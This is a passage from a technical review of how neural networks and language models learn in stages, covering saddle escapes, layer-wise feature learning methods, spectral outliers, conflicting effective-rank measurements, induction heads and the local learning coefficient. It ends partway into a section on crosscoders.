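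*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tracked how language models learn subject-verb agreement when another noun is nearby, as in "the key to the cabinets is". Breakthroughs greatly improved performance on some groups of sentences and greatly reduced it on others, but the overall score showed little of either change.

Finding such changes in a large model would require many more checkpoints than developers usually keep. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their 9-million-parameter addition model every 20 steps. They warn that checkpoints this frequent may be too expensive for larger models and that wider spacing would weaken the signal.

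## Whether the linear account holds in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, the weight matrices multiply into a single matrix, and we can follow each mode separately. A nonlinear network can't be reduced to a single matrix this way, because its hidden units apply nonlinear activation functions. But smooth activation functions are almost linear near zero, so a network with tiny starting weights behaves almost linearly at first. The linear account should therefore work best at the start of training and become less reliable as the weights grow.

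### Competition between units

Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateaus of several architectures to a wide network's ability to copy a narrower one, for example by keeping its extra units at zero. They prove that if the narrow network has zero gradient, the wide network can copy it and also have zero gradient. The best solution with one unit can therefore be a saddle point for a network with a hundred units.

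A network's architecture affects what it adds after each plateau. A linear network adds a direction, and linear attention adds a head. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative values with zero, adds a kink to its output function.

In a linear network with small random weights, what emerges first depends on the data. In linear attention, the initial weights determine which head grows first, because a head's effect is quadratic in some of its weights. Its growth resembles dv/dt = v², so the head that starts largest becomes much larger than the others, as in the previous section's example. The same process repeats among the remaining heads during the next plateau.

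Luck decides which unit leads, but the data still influence what it learns. Take a network whose hidden units square their inputs. Near the start of training, a unit with input weights u and output weight v follows

dv/dt = uᵀCu

du/dt = 2vCu

where C is the average of yxxᵀ over the examples, with input x and target y. If v is positive, u grows fastest along the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. By the time this component has grown from ε to 1, the component with the second eigenvalue, λ₂, has reached about ε^(1 − λ₂/λ₁). This is the same expression as in Theorem 4 for linear networks. The winning unit therefore favours strong directions, but if the top eigenvalues are equal, luck also decides its direction.

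Zhang and colleagues expect the competition to be at least as strong when a unit's effect depends on a higher power of its weights. If growth follows dv/dt = v³ and two units start at 0.010 and 0.0099, the smaller one has reached only 0.07 when the larger one reaches 1. Under dv/dt = v², it would have reached 0.5.

### The tanh exception

A network can stay close to a narrower one only if training preserves the weight patterns that let several units act as one. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's input weights doubles its output. Two units therefore act as one if the input and output weights of one are the same positive multiple of the other's, and gradient descent with very small steps keeps that multiple fixed.

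The tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, is approximately linear only near zero. Tanh(0.1) is 0.100 and tanh(0.2) is 0.197, almost twice as much, but tanh(1) is 0.762 and tanh(2) is only 0.964. While the weights are small, a two-layer tanh network aligns with one direction, as a linear network does. As the weights grow, units with proportional weights stop computing proportional functions, and their gradients can make their weights no longer proportional before the network gets near the one-unit saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general.

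The related activation function z·tanh(z) gives a different result. It is close to z² near zero, so the units compete, and Zhang and colleagues' simulated network went from saddle to saddle. The early alignment thus depends on how the activation function behaves near zero, while the later stages depend on its shape further from zero.

Their analysis of training covers only two-layer networks. Many deeper networks also moved from saddle to saddle in their simulations, but their rule for predicting what separates the stages in a deep network is a conjecture.

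### How long the first plateau lasts

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) calculates how long a deep network with a smooth activation function, such as tanh, takes to leave its first saddle. The network has a single output and trains on squared error. Its first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the others start with weights of ordinary size.

A linear chain with one unit per layer shows how the delay arises. Each small weight w grows at approximately the rate

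dw/dt = κΓw^(r − 1)

where κ is the product of the larger weights and Γ is the length of the average of yx. The next table gives the time to grow from ε to 0.1 when κΓ = 1.

| Layers with small weights | Time from ε = 0.01 | Time from ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 |

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the nonlinear network's escape time depends on ε in the same way. It is roughly constant for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r − 2)) for larger r. Adding layers with ordinary starting weights changes only a constant factor. In tests with up to six small layers, they fitted this factor at one value of ε for each r, and the formula closely predicted the escape times at other values of ε.

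The theory also shows that a network can learn several features together as it leaves the saddle. Rawal and DeWeese consider a target that is a sum of nonlinear features, each depending on one input direction. Near the saddle, learning depends only on the average of yx, which is a sum of vectors, one from each feature. The network learns this sum, so its overlaps with all the features grow at once, in proportions that the target and the input covariance fix in advance.

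Features can also cancel each other. If two features contribute perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, Γ is 5. If the same vectors point in opposite directions instead, Γ is 1 and the plateau lasts about five times as long, other things being equal.

This single escape agrees with linear theory, because the input-output correlation matrix has at most one mode when there is only one output. Any later stages must come from the nonlinear part of the target, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory also requires Γ to be above zero. For example, if y = x² and the inputs are symmetric around zero, the average of yx is zero and the theory gives no escape time.

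### Power iteration on a label-weighted covariance

To describe what happens beyond this linear correlation, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, use a matrix like C at every layer. They assume that each layer starts with much smaller weights than the layer below it, and that the layers train in sequence, starting with the lowest. Let z be the representation that enters a layer, and let y be a label whose average is zero. Early in training, each neuron's weights w change in proportion to a mixture of

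E[yz] and E[yzzᵀ]w

where E means the average over the training examples. For the lowest layer, the first term is the average of yx, whose length is Γ. The second term repeatedly multiplies w by the same matrix. In a talk on the method, Dandi and colleagues therefore describe each neuron as an approximate power iteration. All the neurons in a layer use the same matrix but start from different random weights.

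The labels change which directions count as strong. Suppose half the images are animals with y = 1, half are vehicles with y = −1, and the average of z is zero in both groups. One direction has a variance of 10 in both groups, and another has a variance of 2 for animals and 1 for vehicles. In the label-weighted matrix, the first has an eigenvalue of (10 − 10)/2 = 0 and the second has an eigenvalue of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The layer doesn't amplify the direction with the most variance because that direction doesn't help to separate the groups. A direction with more variance for vehicles has a negative eigenvalue, but some neurons amplify it because their random multipliers have the opposite sign. The absolute size of the eigenvalue therefore determines how strongly the layer amplifies a direction.

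Dandi and colleagues turn this into a method called Neural Low-Degree Filtering, or Neural LoFi:

1. Compute the two averages from the current representation, and keep the direction of E[yz] and the strongest eigenvectors of E[yzzᵀ].
2. Project the representation onto these directions.
3. Pass the result through random weights and a nonlinear function to get the next representation.
4. Repeat for each layer, then fit the output weights.

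Neural LoFi keeps a chosen number of directions and weights them equally, whereas power iteration would give increasing weight to the strongest. Neural LoFi therefore predicts which directions a layer tends to learn, but not that the layer learns them one at a time.

The random nonlinear step can reveal structure that was hidden in the previous representation. Dandi and colleagues constructed a two-level target, in which the label depends on a quadratic combination of hidden features that are themselves quadratic in the inputs. A method with fixed features needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, where d is the number of inputs. In their experiments, Neural LoFi's error began to fall at around d^2.5 examples. For d = 100, that is 100,000 examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constant factors. The order in which a deep network can learn structure therefore depends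 on what its lower layers have already learned.

### Comparison with gradient descent on real images

Dandi and colleagues tested Neural LoFi on telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their slides compare its test error with that of gradient descent after 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent early in training and when there were few training images. Gradient descent overtook it with enough data and more steps, and did so sooner when all layers trained together.

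Dandi and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, because two methods with similar error rates can learn different features. They trained a network with four hidden layers from eight random starts. At intervals, they measured how much the space spanned by each layer's eight strongest directions overlapped with the directions that Neural LoFi selected.

When the layers were trained in sequence, the overlap rose in clean steps, increasing in the layer being trained and staying roughly constant in the finished ones. These clean steps disappeared when all the layers were trained jointly. They therefore came mainly from the training schedule and are not evidence that ordinary training has such stages.

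The method also predicts how many examples a network needs to find a direction. With few examples, chance correlations with the labels hide weak directions. These chance correlations shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so a direction with half the correlation needs about four times as many examples if the number of competing directions stays the same. On CIFAR-10, Dandi and colleagues computed eigenvectors from samples of different sizes and compared them with eigenvectors from 60,000 images. Each eigenvector began to match its large-sample version near the predicted sample size. But these transitions occur as the dataset grows, so they do not show that a single network goes through them during training.

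### Coupling between layers

Training layers in sequence leaves out the effect of higher layers on lower ones. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, add this effect in an extension called BackLoFi. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights ω, the equations near the start are, up to a constant,

dw/dt = Aᵀω

dω/dt = Aw

Here A is the average of y times the product of two vectors: the representation below the neuron and the sensitivity of the output to the layer above. These equations have the same form as those for a and b in a two-layer linear network before the error starts to shrink. Each pair of singular vectors of A connects a feature in a lower layer to a response in a higher layer, and the two grow together.

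The coupling can reveal features that the original method misses. Suppose Z and S are independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is their product, y = ZS. The average of yS is zero, so S seems unrelated to the label. If a higher layer has already learned Z, it can weight each example by Z, and the average of yZS is 1. Dandi and colleagues tested a more complicated target based on this principle. BackLoFi and joint gradient descent learned its hidden features, while Neural LoFi and sequential gradient descent did not.

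On CIFAR-10, BackLoFi had a lower test error than Neural LoFi at every training-set size. A convolutional BackLoFi network trained on 5,000 images came within 0.15 percentage points of the test error of a Neural LoFi network trained on 50,000. With 500 images, BackLoFi's test error was two points lower than that of joint gradient descent. On the largest training sets, gradient descent did better, and BackLoFi's error was about halfway between those of gradient descent and Neural LoFi. Dandi and colleagues chose the settings of these methods by their test error, which makes small differences less reliable.

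In a deep nonlinear network, the strength of a direction depends on what the other layers have learned as well as on the data. A direction can become strong because lower layers have transformed the input or because higher layers have learned something that makes it useful.

### When a direction becomes visible in a spectrum

Researchers often look for learned directions by checking whether any eigenvalues are clearly separated from the rest. Suppose we record 2,000 vectors with 500 dimensions each, and they contain only noise with variance 1 in every direction. The true eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are all 1, but the measured ones spread out because the sample is limited. They range from (1 − √c)² to (1 + √c)², where c is the ratio of dimensions to samples. Here c is 0.25, so the range is 0.25 to 2.25.

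Now suppose one direction has a larger true variance, ℓ, because it also contains a signal. Its eigenvalue leaves the noise range only if ℓ is greater than 1 + √c, or 1.5. In large samples, it then appears near

ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ − 1)

The next table gives some examples. Its last column is the squared cosine of the angle between the measured and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| True variance ℓ | Largest measured eigenvalue | Match with the true direction |
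|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 0.83 |

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described this kind of transition in 2005. A direction can exist without affecting the largest eigenvalue. If its variance rises steadily from 1 to 3 during training, the largest eigenvalue stays near 2.25 until the variance passes 1.5, then starts to rise. An observer could mistake that rise for the sudden arrival of a new direction.

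The transition also depends on sample size. With 8,000 vectors instead of 2,000, the threshold falls to 1.25 and the noise range ends at 1.56, so a direction with variance 1.4 becomes visible as an eigenvalue of about 1.62. Dandi and colleagues found a similar effect in the label-weighted matrices of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With few images, the leading eigenvalues lay inside the noise range. As the number of images grew, the task-relevant eigenvalues separated from that range.

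### Outliers in weight matrices

A weight matrix has a similar noise range because its starting values are random. Each training step adds products of activations and error signals to the matrix, and when these accumulate along the same direction, they can push a singular value out of the range. But the simple formula requires the added structure to be independent of the noise, and it is not, because the error signals pass back through the same random weights.

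In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026) derived a condition that accounts for this dependence and predicts the training step at which the first outlier singular value appears. They call this step the BBP time, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. The outliers grow larger when the network learns features more strongly. The predictions were accurate for a three-hidden-layer tanh network that learned a simple polynomial.

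The timing also depends on how researchers scale the network. In deep linear networks with a scaling designed to keep feature learning comparable across widths, the outliers emerged at similar times in narrow and wide networks. Under a scaling that approaches the lazy regime as width grows, the timing varied much more.

Solving the exact equations for CIFAR-10 was too difficult, so Lauditi and colleagues checked only the general pattern. They trained ResNets, convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, at widths from 256 to 2,048. After thousands of steps, a few outliers had separated from an otherwise unchanged noise range. Even the narrowest networks behaved much like the widest.

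This pattern broke down on tasks with many possible outputs. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, an image dataset with many classes, most singular values shifted downwards and a tail extended beyond the original noise range. Language models trained on 4 billion tokens showed a similar change across the spectrum. One was 768 units wide but had about 50,000 possible output tokens, so training could change far more than a few directions. Lauditi and colleagues offer a linear model of this case, but it covers only a single gradient step, so there is no theory yet of when learned directions become visible in a language model's weights. There may be no clear moment when they do.

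### High-variance components in ResNet-50

In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) give more direct evidence about the order of learning. They trained ResNet-50 vision models on ImageNet and computed the principal components of the finished network's activations (the eigenvectors of the activation covariance matrix). They then projected the activations from every epoch onto these fixed directions.

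The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance developed progressively, and some did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons did not divide clearly into early-developing and late-developing ones. The components still developed in the same order when Chen and Bonner added spatial constraints that made neurons with similar functions cluster together.

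This result, from a network far more complex than those in the theory, supports the claim that networks learn strong directions first. It provides little evidence about whether learning happens in discrete stages, because the measurements are one epoch, or more than a million images, apart. The study is also a conference abstract that gives no numerical measure of development.

Defining the components by the finished network creates two further problems. It can hide a direction that was strong early in training but later faded, because that direction would not be among the finished network's main components. It can also make weak components appear to develop late even if the network learned them early. Suppose two final components have variances of 100 and 1, and an earlier representation is the same except for a rotation of about 6 degrees in the plane they span. Measured along the final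 directions, the strong component's activations have a correlation of more than 0.999 with their final values. The weak component's correlation is only 0.71, because the rotation mixes a little of the strong component into its measured activations. Comparing these results with components recomputed at each epoch would help separate this effect from a real difference in when the network learned them.

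## Why measurements of effective rank disagree

Chen and Bonner's results depend partly on the fixed directions along which they measured. Measuring effective rank doesn't require such directions, but it involves other choices. These choices help explain why papers report expansion, collapse or little change in similar language models.

### Results that seem to conflict

*NITP* reports a "rapid and monotonic collapse" in effective rank under ordinary next-token training. The researchers trained their own models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the last layer at regular intervals. The effective rank levelled off early and did not recover. By contrast, Li and colleagues' three phases include a long expansion in effective rank.

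*NITP* treats the collapse as harmful and counters it by also training the last layer to predict an early layer's representation of the next token. This kept the effective rank higher and raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 40.3 to 42.9. The loss on held-out text barely changed (1.840 instead of 1.841), so models with different effective ranks can predict text almost equally well. But the higher rank may not explain the better scores, since a penalty that only pushed the representations of different tokens apart did not improve a smaller model's scores.

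In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models, varying the batch size, learning rate, weight decay and amount of text. They mainly measured the unembedding matrix, the output weights that turn the last layer's vector into a score for each token. Its effective rank mostly reflected the training settings. The last layer's activations had a higher effective rank, which varied much less between models.

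*LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* trained Qwen3-0.6B to forecast time series. When training started from the model's language-trained weights, the average effective rank over its 28 layers fell from about 50 to 27, but it rose in the middle layers. When training started from random weights, the average fell from about 440 to 10 within 500 steps, and effective rank fell in all the layers together.

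The table compares what these studies measured, along with Li and colleagues' study and Wang's.

| Study | What it measured | Formula uses | Input | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Last layer, final token | Eigenvalues, assuming centred activations | Web text | Public checkpoints | Falls, rises, falls |
| *NITP* | Last layer, all tokens | Eigenvalues, centred | Training batches | Regular intervals | Falls and stays low |
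| *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* | All layers, all tokens except the first | Eigenvalues, centred | Time series and text | Saved checkpoints | Depends on the layer and the starting weights |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Unembedding weights | Singular values | None | Mostly after training | Depends on training settings |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Last layer, final token | Singular values | Text | After training | Varies little between settings |
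| Wang | Last and middle layers, all tokens | Both, with and without centring | Instructions and answers | Before and during post-training | Depends on the formula |

### One formula, two matrices

Researchers apply Roy and Vetterli's formula either to the singular values of the activation matrix or to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the centred activations, so using them gives strong directions much more weight.

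Suppose an activation matrix has one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 1:

- **Singular values:** They add up to 199. The strong direction has a share of 50 per cent, and the weak ones share the rest. The entropy is 2.98 and the effective rank is about 20.
- **Squared singular values:** They add up to 10,099. The strong direction has a share of 99 per cent, the entropy is 0.10 and the effective rank is about 1.1.

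The two versions can also move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a matrix starts with ten singular values of 10 and ninety of 0.1. During training, one of the strong values grows to 30 and all the weak ones to 1. The singular-value version rises from 16 to 48 because the many weak directions now have a larger share. The eigenvalue version falls from 10.1 to 8.3 because the strongest direction now holds almost half the variance. Two researchers could therefore correctly report expansion or concentration in the same matrix, depending on which version they used.

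Papers use the name "RankMe" for more than one version of effective rank. Garrido and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for the singular values of uncentred activations, and Wang follows that definition. Li and colleagues use the same name for the eigenvalue version. Kulkarni and colleagues use singular values but call the result effective rank. They also divide it by its largest possible value, so a score of one half means 32 directions in their narrowest models and 384 in their widest.

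### Very large activations

Transformers often produce a few activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, so their effective rank is 1,000. If one token in every thousand also has an activation of 10,000 in one of these directions, the variance along that direction rises by about 10,000²/1,000, or 100,000, and makes up 99 per cent of the total. The eigenvalue version of effective rank then drops to about 1.1, although 999 tokens in every thousand are unchanged, while the singular-value version drops only to about 330.

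Wang found this effect in the middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B before any further training. One direction held 99.5 per cent of the variance. Effective rank, out of a possible 1,024, was 1.06 when computed from eigenvalues and 120 when computed from singular values. The eigenvalue version can hardly fall further, whatever happens to the other directions, because its minimum is 1.

A common solution is to rescale each token's vector to the same length before computing the covariance. In the example, the unusual tokens then add only 1 to the variance along their direction, and the effective rank returns to almost 1,000. Rescaling raised Wang's middle-layer value from 1.06 to 309. It hardly changed the last layer's value of 193, because the model had already applied a similar rescaling there.

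The time-series researchers left out the first token instead, because it attracts much of the attention in a transformer and often has extreme activations. Using the eigenvalue version on the same model, they found an average effective rank of about 165 across all layers on ordinary text. Their texts and layers differ from Wang's, but the treatment of extreme activations probably explains much of the gap between 165 and 1.06.

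### Centring

Without centring, the average activation vector counts as an extra direction. Suppose a cloud of activations has a variance of 1 in each of three directions, and its average is 3 units from zero along one of them. The singular-value version of effective rank is 3 with centring and 2.55 without. If the average moves to 1 unit from zero and the cloud keeps its shape, the uncentred value rises to 2.96 while the centred value stays at 3.

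Centring changed the direction of the result in two of the three runs in one of Wang's experiments. When he trained Qwen3-0.6B further with a learning rate that was too high, the centred singular-value version of effective rank fell in all three runs, by 5 to 16. The uncentred version rose in two of them, by 14 and 11, and fell by 1.5 in the third. He only trained one small model further, so the experiment doesn't show how often centring reverses a trend in pretraining.

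The same issue affects a second measure in *NITP*, the cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. This similarity rose throughout ordinary training, which *NITP* treats as further evidence of collapse, but the paper does not describe centring the vectors first. If a cloud of vectors moves away from zero without changing shape, the vectors point in increasingly similar directions while their centred effective rank stays the same. Rising similarity is therefore weak evidence that the representation uses fewer directions.

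### Weights and activations

The effective rank of the unembedding matrix describes the output weights, which are the same for every input. The effective rank of the activations also depends on the text the model receives.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that small batches lowered the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, especially in the smallest models. They suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients of small batches and repeatedly push the weights in similar directions. Larger batches raised the effective rank, but the loss got worse beyond a certain batch size.

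Stronger weight decay also raised effective rank, which seems to conflict with the grokking experiments, where weight decay was a likely cause of concentration. In this study, weight decay may have kept the most frequently updated directions from growing too large, while in grokking it may have removed a memorised solution. Both explanations could be true, but neither study tested them against each other.

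The models trained on more text also had higher effective ranks. But Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches for larger amounts of text to keep the number of steps similar, so either the additional text or the larger batches could explain the increase.

The effective rank of the last layer's activations for the final token was about the same at every batch size, but it rose under strong weight decay and fell when the learning rate stayed higher at the end of training. These measurements compare finished models, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. Representations could collapse, expand and concentrate during training and still end with a similar effective rank in every model.

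Across all 108 models, loss also tended to be lower when the unembedding weight matrix had a higher effective rank (correlation −0.70), but higher when the activations did (0.77). When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlations shrank to −0.13 and −0.12, and neither was statistically significant. Researchers who ignored the settings and measured only the weights or only the activations could therefore have concluded that a high effective rank was good or bad, depending on which they measured.

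They also tracked the effective rank of the unembedding matrix during training in three very similar models. In Pythia-14M, it dropped sharply near the end, as the loss rose. An OLMo-style model with the same configuration, except for how it arranged attention, showed neither change. A version trained on less text in smaller batches ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise, so low effective rank in this matrix was not enough to cause the late rise in loss. The measure was the same in all three models, so the differences must come from the models, their training or chance.

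### Layers, inputs and starting weights

An average over layers can hide changes in opposite directions. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, the language-trained model's average effective rank fell by almost half, but it rose in roughly layers 8 to 17 while falling in the early and late layers. Two studies of this model could therefore disagree about whether its representations had concentrated or expanded if one measured only the last layer and the other only the middle layers.

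Effective rank also depends on the input used to measure it. As the language-trained model learned to forecast, its effective rank on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25, much further than on time series, even though both measurements used the same weights. The fall accompanied a large loss of language ability on text and better forecasts on time series.

The difference between random and language-trained starting weights does not come from the measurement, because the researchers treated both models alike. But the language-trained forecasting model may have concentrated for a different reason than Li and colleagues' small model, which concentrated only when it was trained with cross-entropy and had fewer dimensions than it needed. The forecasting model used a different loss function and had 1,024 dimensions for its 1,024 possible output values.

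The interval between checkpoints also matters, because the effective rank of the randomly initialized model fell so quickly. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the fall would have appeared only as a difference between two points, and without a measurement at the start, it would have been missed entirely.

### Training time and layer depth

Some papers use similar words for changes across a model's layers rather than changes during training. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) describes three phases in which effective rank expands, stabilises and concentrates from the first layer of a trained model to the last. Li and colleagues' phases run from the start of training to the end.

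Lombardo and colleagues studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models. At each layer, they trained a linear map to predict the model's final output from that layer's vector. They compared the directions that mattered most to each map between neighbouring layers. These directions became more similar over roughly the first 20 per cent of the layers, stayed similar for the next 59 per cent and diverged over the last 21 per cent.

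The effective rank of the activations rose in the first phase and levelled off in the second. The concentration in the third phase is mainly in the updates, the vectors each layer adds to the activations it receives. The effective rank of the updates fell in seven of the eight models, while their size grew as much as tenfold. This can happen without the activations themselves occupying fewer directions.

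Effective rank can go through phases across a network's layers without going through phases over training, and vice versa. For example, three layers could have effective ranks of 50, 200 and 100 at every checkpoint, or all three could have an effective rank of 100 at one checkpoint, 50 at the next and 150 at the third. Lombardo and colleagues' results therefore neither support nor contradict the three phases of pretraining, even though both studies include OLMo-2 models.

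### The disagreement that remains

The conflict between *NITP* and Li and colleagues is the hardest to explain. Both studies measured the last layer during next-token training and used the eigenvalue version of effective rank, so the formula is not the reason. The choice of text probably isn't either, because Li and colleagues found the same phases with several kinds of text.

The measurements may disagree because *NITP* used every token, while Li and colleagues used only the final token of each passage. If a few tokens developed extreme activations early in training, and the researchers measured them before the model's final rescaling, those tokens could keep the eigenvalue version of effective rank low while the other tokens spread out. Or the models may really have developed differently because their architectures, data and training settings differed.

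Researchers could test the first explanation without training a new model by measuring the same Pythia checkpoints on the same text, with the same number of vectors, once using all tokens and once using only final tokens. They would need to take both measurements with and without rescaling each vector. If the expansion disappeared when they used all tokens, the choice of tokens could explain the conflict. If it remained, they would have to look for the cause in training.

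That second test would require new models that differ in one setting at a time, such as batch size, weight decay or learning-rate schedule. It would also need several random seeds and closely spaced early checkpoints. If the researchers saved the average activation vector and the covariance matrix for every checkpoint and layer, others could calculate effective rank both with and without centring.

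## Whether language models form circuits and features in stages

Effective rank doesn't identify the directions it counts, so researchers who want to know what a model has learned look for specific features and circuits. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one operation.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit lets a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Take a passage that mentions "Mrs Abernathy" and, some sentences later, contains "Mrs" again. If we treat the surname as a single token, the circuit raises its probability in two steps:

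1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Abernathy" then holds a record that the preceding token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. It finds the position of "Abernathy" and raises the probability of that name.

The second head is useful only once the first one works, so the circuit needs at least two layers and its parts have a natural order.

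Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form in a short window early in training. The loss curve has a small bump in that window, where the flattening curve briefly falls faster and then flattens again. In the same window, models get much better at using earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump. *Learning to Read Out* puts the change at roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training in large models.

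Few other circuits are known to have a visible effect on the average loss. This one probably does because repeated names and phrases are common in text.

### What the local learning coefficient measures

To find changes that leave no bump, some researchers use the local learning coefficient, written λ. It comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models in which many different weights can produce the same output. Take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks approximately as

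volume ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant. (The full formula can include a logarithmic factor.) The table gives the coefficient for some simple losses.

| Loss near the minimum | Region with loss below ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Interval of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | Disc of area πε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ free | Strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If ε is 0.0001, the interval for w² is 0.02 wide and the one for w⁴ is 0.2 wide. The flatter valley leaves more room for the weight to vary, so its coefficient is lower. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the coefficient, and weights that can compensate for each other add less than they would independently. For example, a mode in a two-layer linear network has two weights and a loss of (s − ab)²/2, but its coefficient is only 1/2 because a can grow while b shrinks without changing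 the loss. The coefficient therefore measures complexity without counting redundant weights.

Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a transformer. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint while pulling them towards low loss and towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss during this movement, multiplied by a constant. It is low if the weights can move far without raising the loss much. The coefficient is defined only at a minimum, and a model in the middle of training is not at one, but Hoogland and colleagues applied the estimate throughout training and found that it was stable if the pull towards the starting point was strong enough.

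The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian inference, which weighs all possible weights by how well they fit the data. With n examples, it favours the solution with the smallest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.45 and a coefficient of 30. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 569 and 657, so inference favours the simple solution. With 10,000 examples, the totals are 5,092 and 4,776, so inference favours the complex one. The preference switches at about 3,200 examples, and the switch can be abrupt even though the data accumulate gradually.

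Neural networks train by gradient descent, so this is only an analogy, although small autoencoders go through rapid transitions under both methods. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the coefficient rose in steps as an agent in a simple grid world improved, but it describes the link to stages in transformers as conjectural.

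### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The coefficient divided its training into five stages, and the first four matched changes in what the model did:

1. It learned which token tends to follow which.
2. It began to use the position of tokens and learned common phrases of several tokens.
3. Previous-token heads formed.
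4. Induction heads formed, and the model got better at using earlier text.

They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on regression problems. Each input contained several examples of a linear rule, and the rule changed from one input to the next. The model first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to work out the rule from them, and finally specialised in the kinds of problem it saw in training. For both models, training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

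This is good evidence about the order of the changes, but weaker evidence that they happen in discrete stages, because of how the method places the boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of the coefficient against the logarithm of training time and put a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. A coefficient that slowly rises and then slowly falls has a slope of zero at its peak, so the method would divide training into two stages even if nothing changed abruptly. Hoogland and colleagues also expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models.

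### How the influence of training examples changes

If a model learns in stages, an example that helps at one stage might do harm at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring the influence of one example on another. Influence here means how much the loss on the second example would change if the first counted slightly more in training. The researchers varied the weights near a checkpoint, as is done to estimate the local learning coefficient, and checked whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together. If so, training on one example should help with the other.

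The theory predicts that influence peaks during a transition. Suppose half the sampled weights have made the transition, which lowers the loss on one example by 2 and on another by 1. The mixture then adds ½ × ½ × 2 × 1 = 0.5 to the covariance of the two losses. When 90 per cent have made the transition, it adds only 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.18. If the transition instead raises the loss on the second example, the contribution is negative and the first example harms performance on the second.

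Lee and colleagues first checked this in a two-layer linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants, as in the work of Saxe and colleagues. The example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hindered that learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog showed the same pattern. Removing examples for only a short period had the largest effect when their measured influence was at its peak.

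They then grouped the tokens in ordinary text by role and measured influence between the groups in Pythia models. Very early in training, opening and closing brackets and similar marks had a helpful influence on each other, but this soon reversed as the models learned to tell them apart. Among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, influence grew from around step 128 until about step 30,000, then fell.

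The change of sign supports the view that what a model can learn from an example depends on what it already knows. However, the rise lasts from step 128 to step 30,000, a fifth of training, so it is hardly a sudden transition. Lee and colleagues report the clearest causal result, from a small language model they trained. Giving repeated patterns more weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when the circuit was beginning to form than it did earlier.

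### Following features with crosscoders

Influence shows which examples matter at a given time, but not what the model has learned from them. A sparse dictionary can help with this. It describes each activation vector as a sum of a few features, chosen from a list of thousands. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to every checkpoint, though, they can't easily tell which feature in one corresponds to which in another. A crosscoder solves this problem by fitting all the checkpoints together:

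activations at checkpoint t ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ(t) + b(t)

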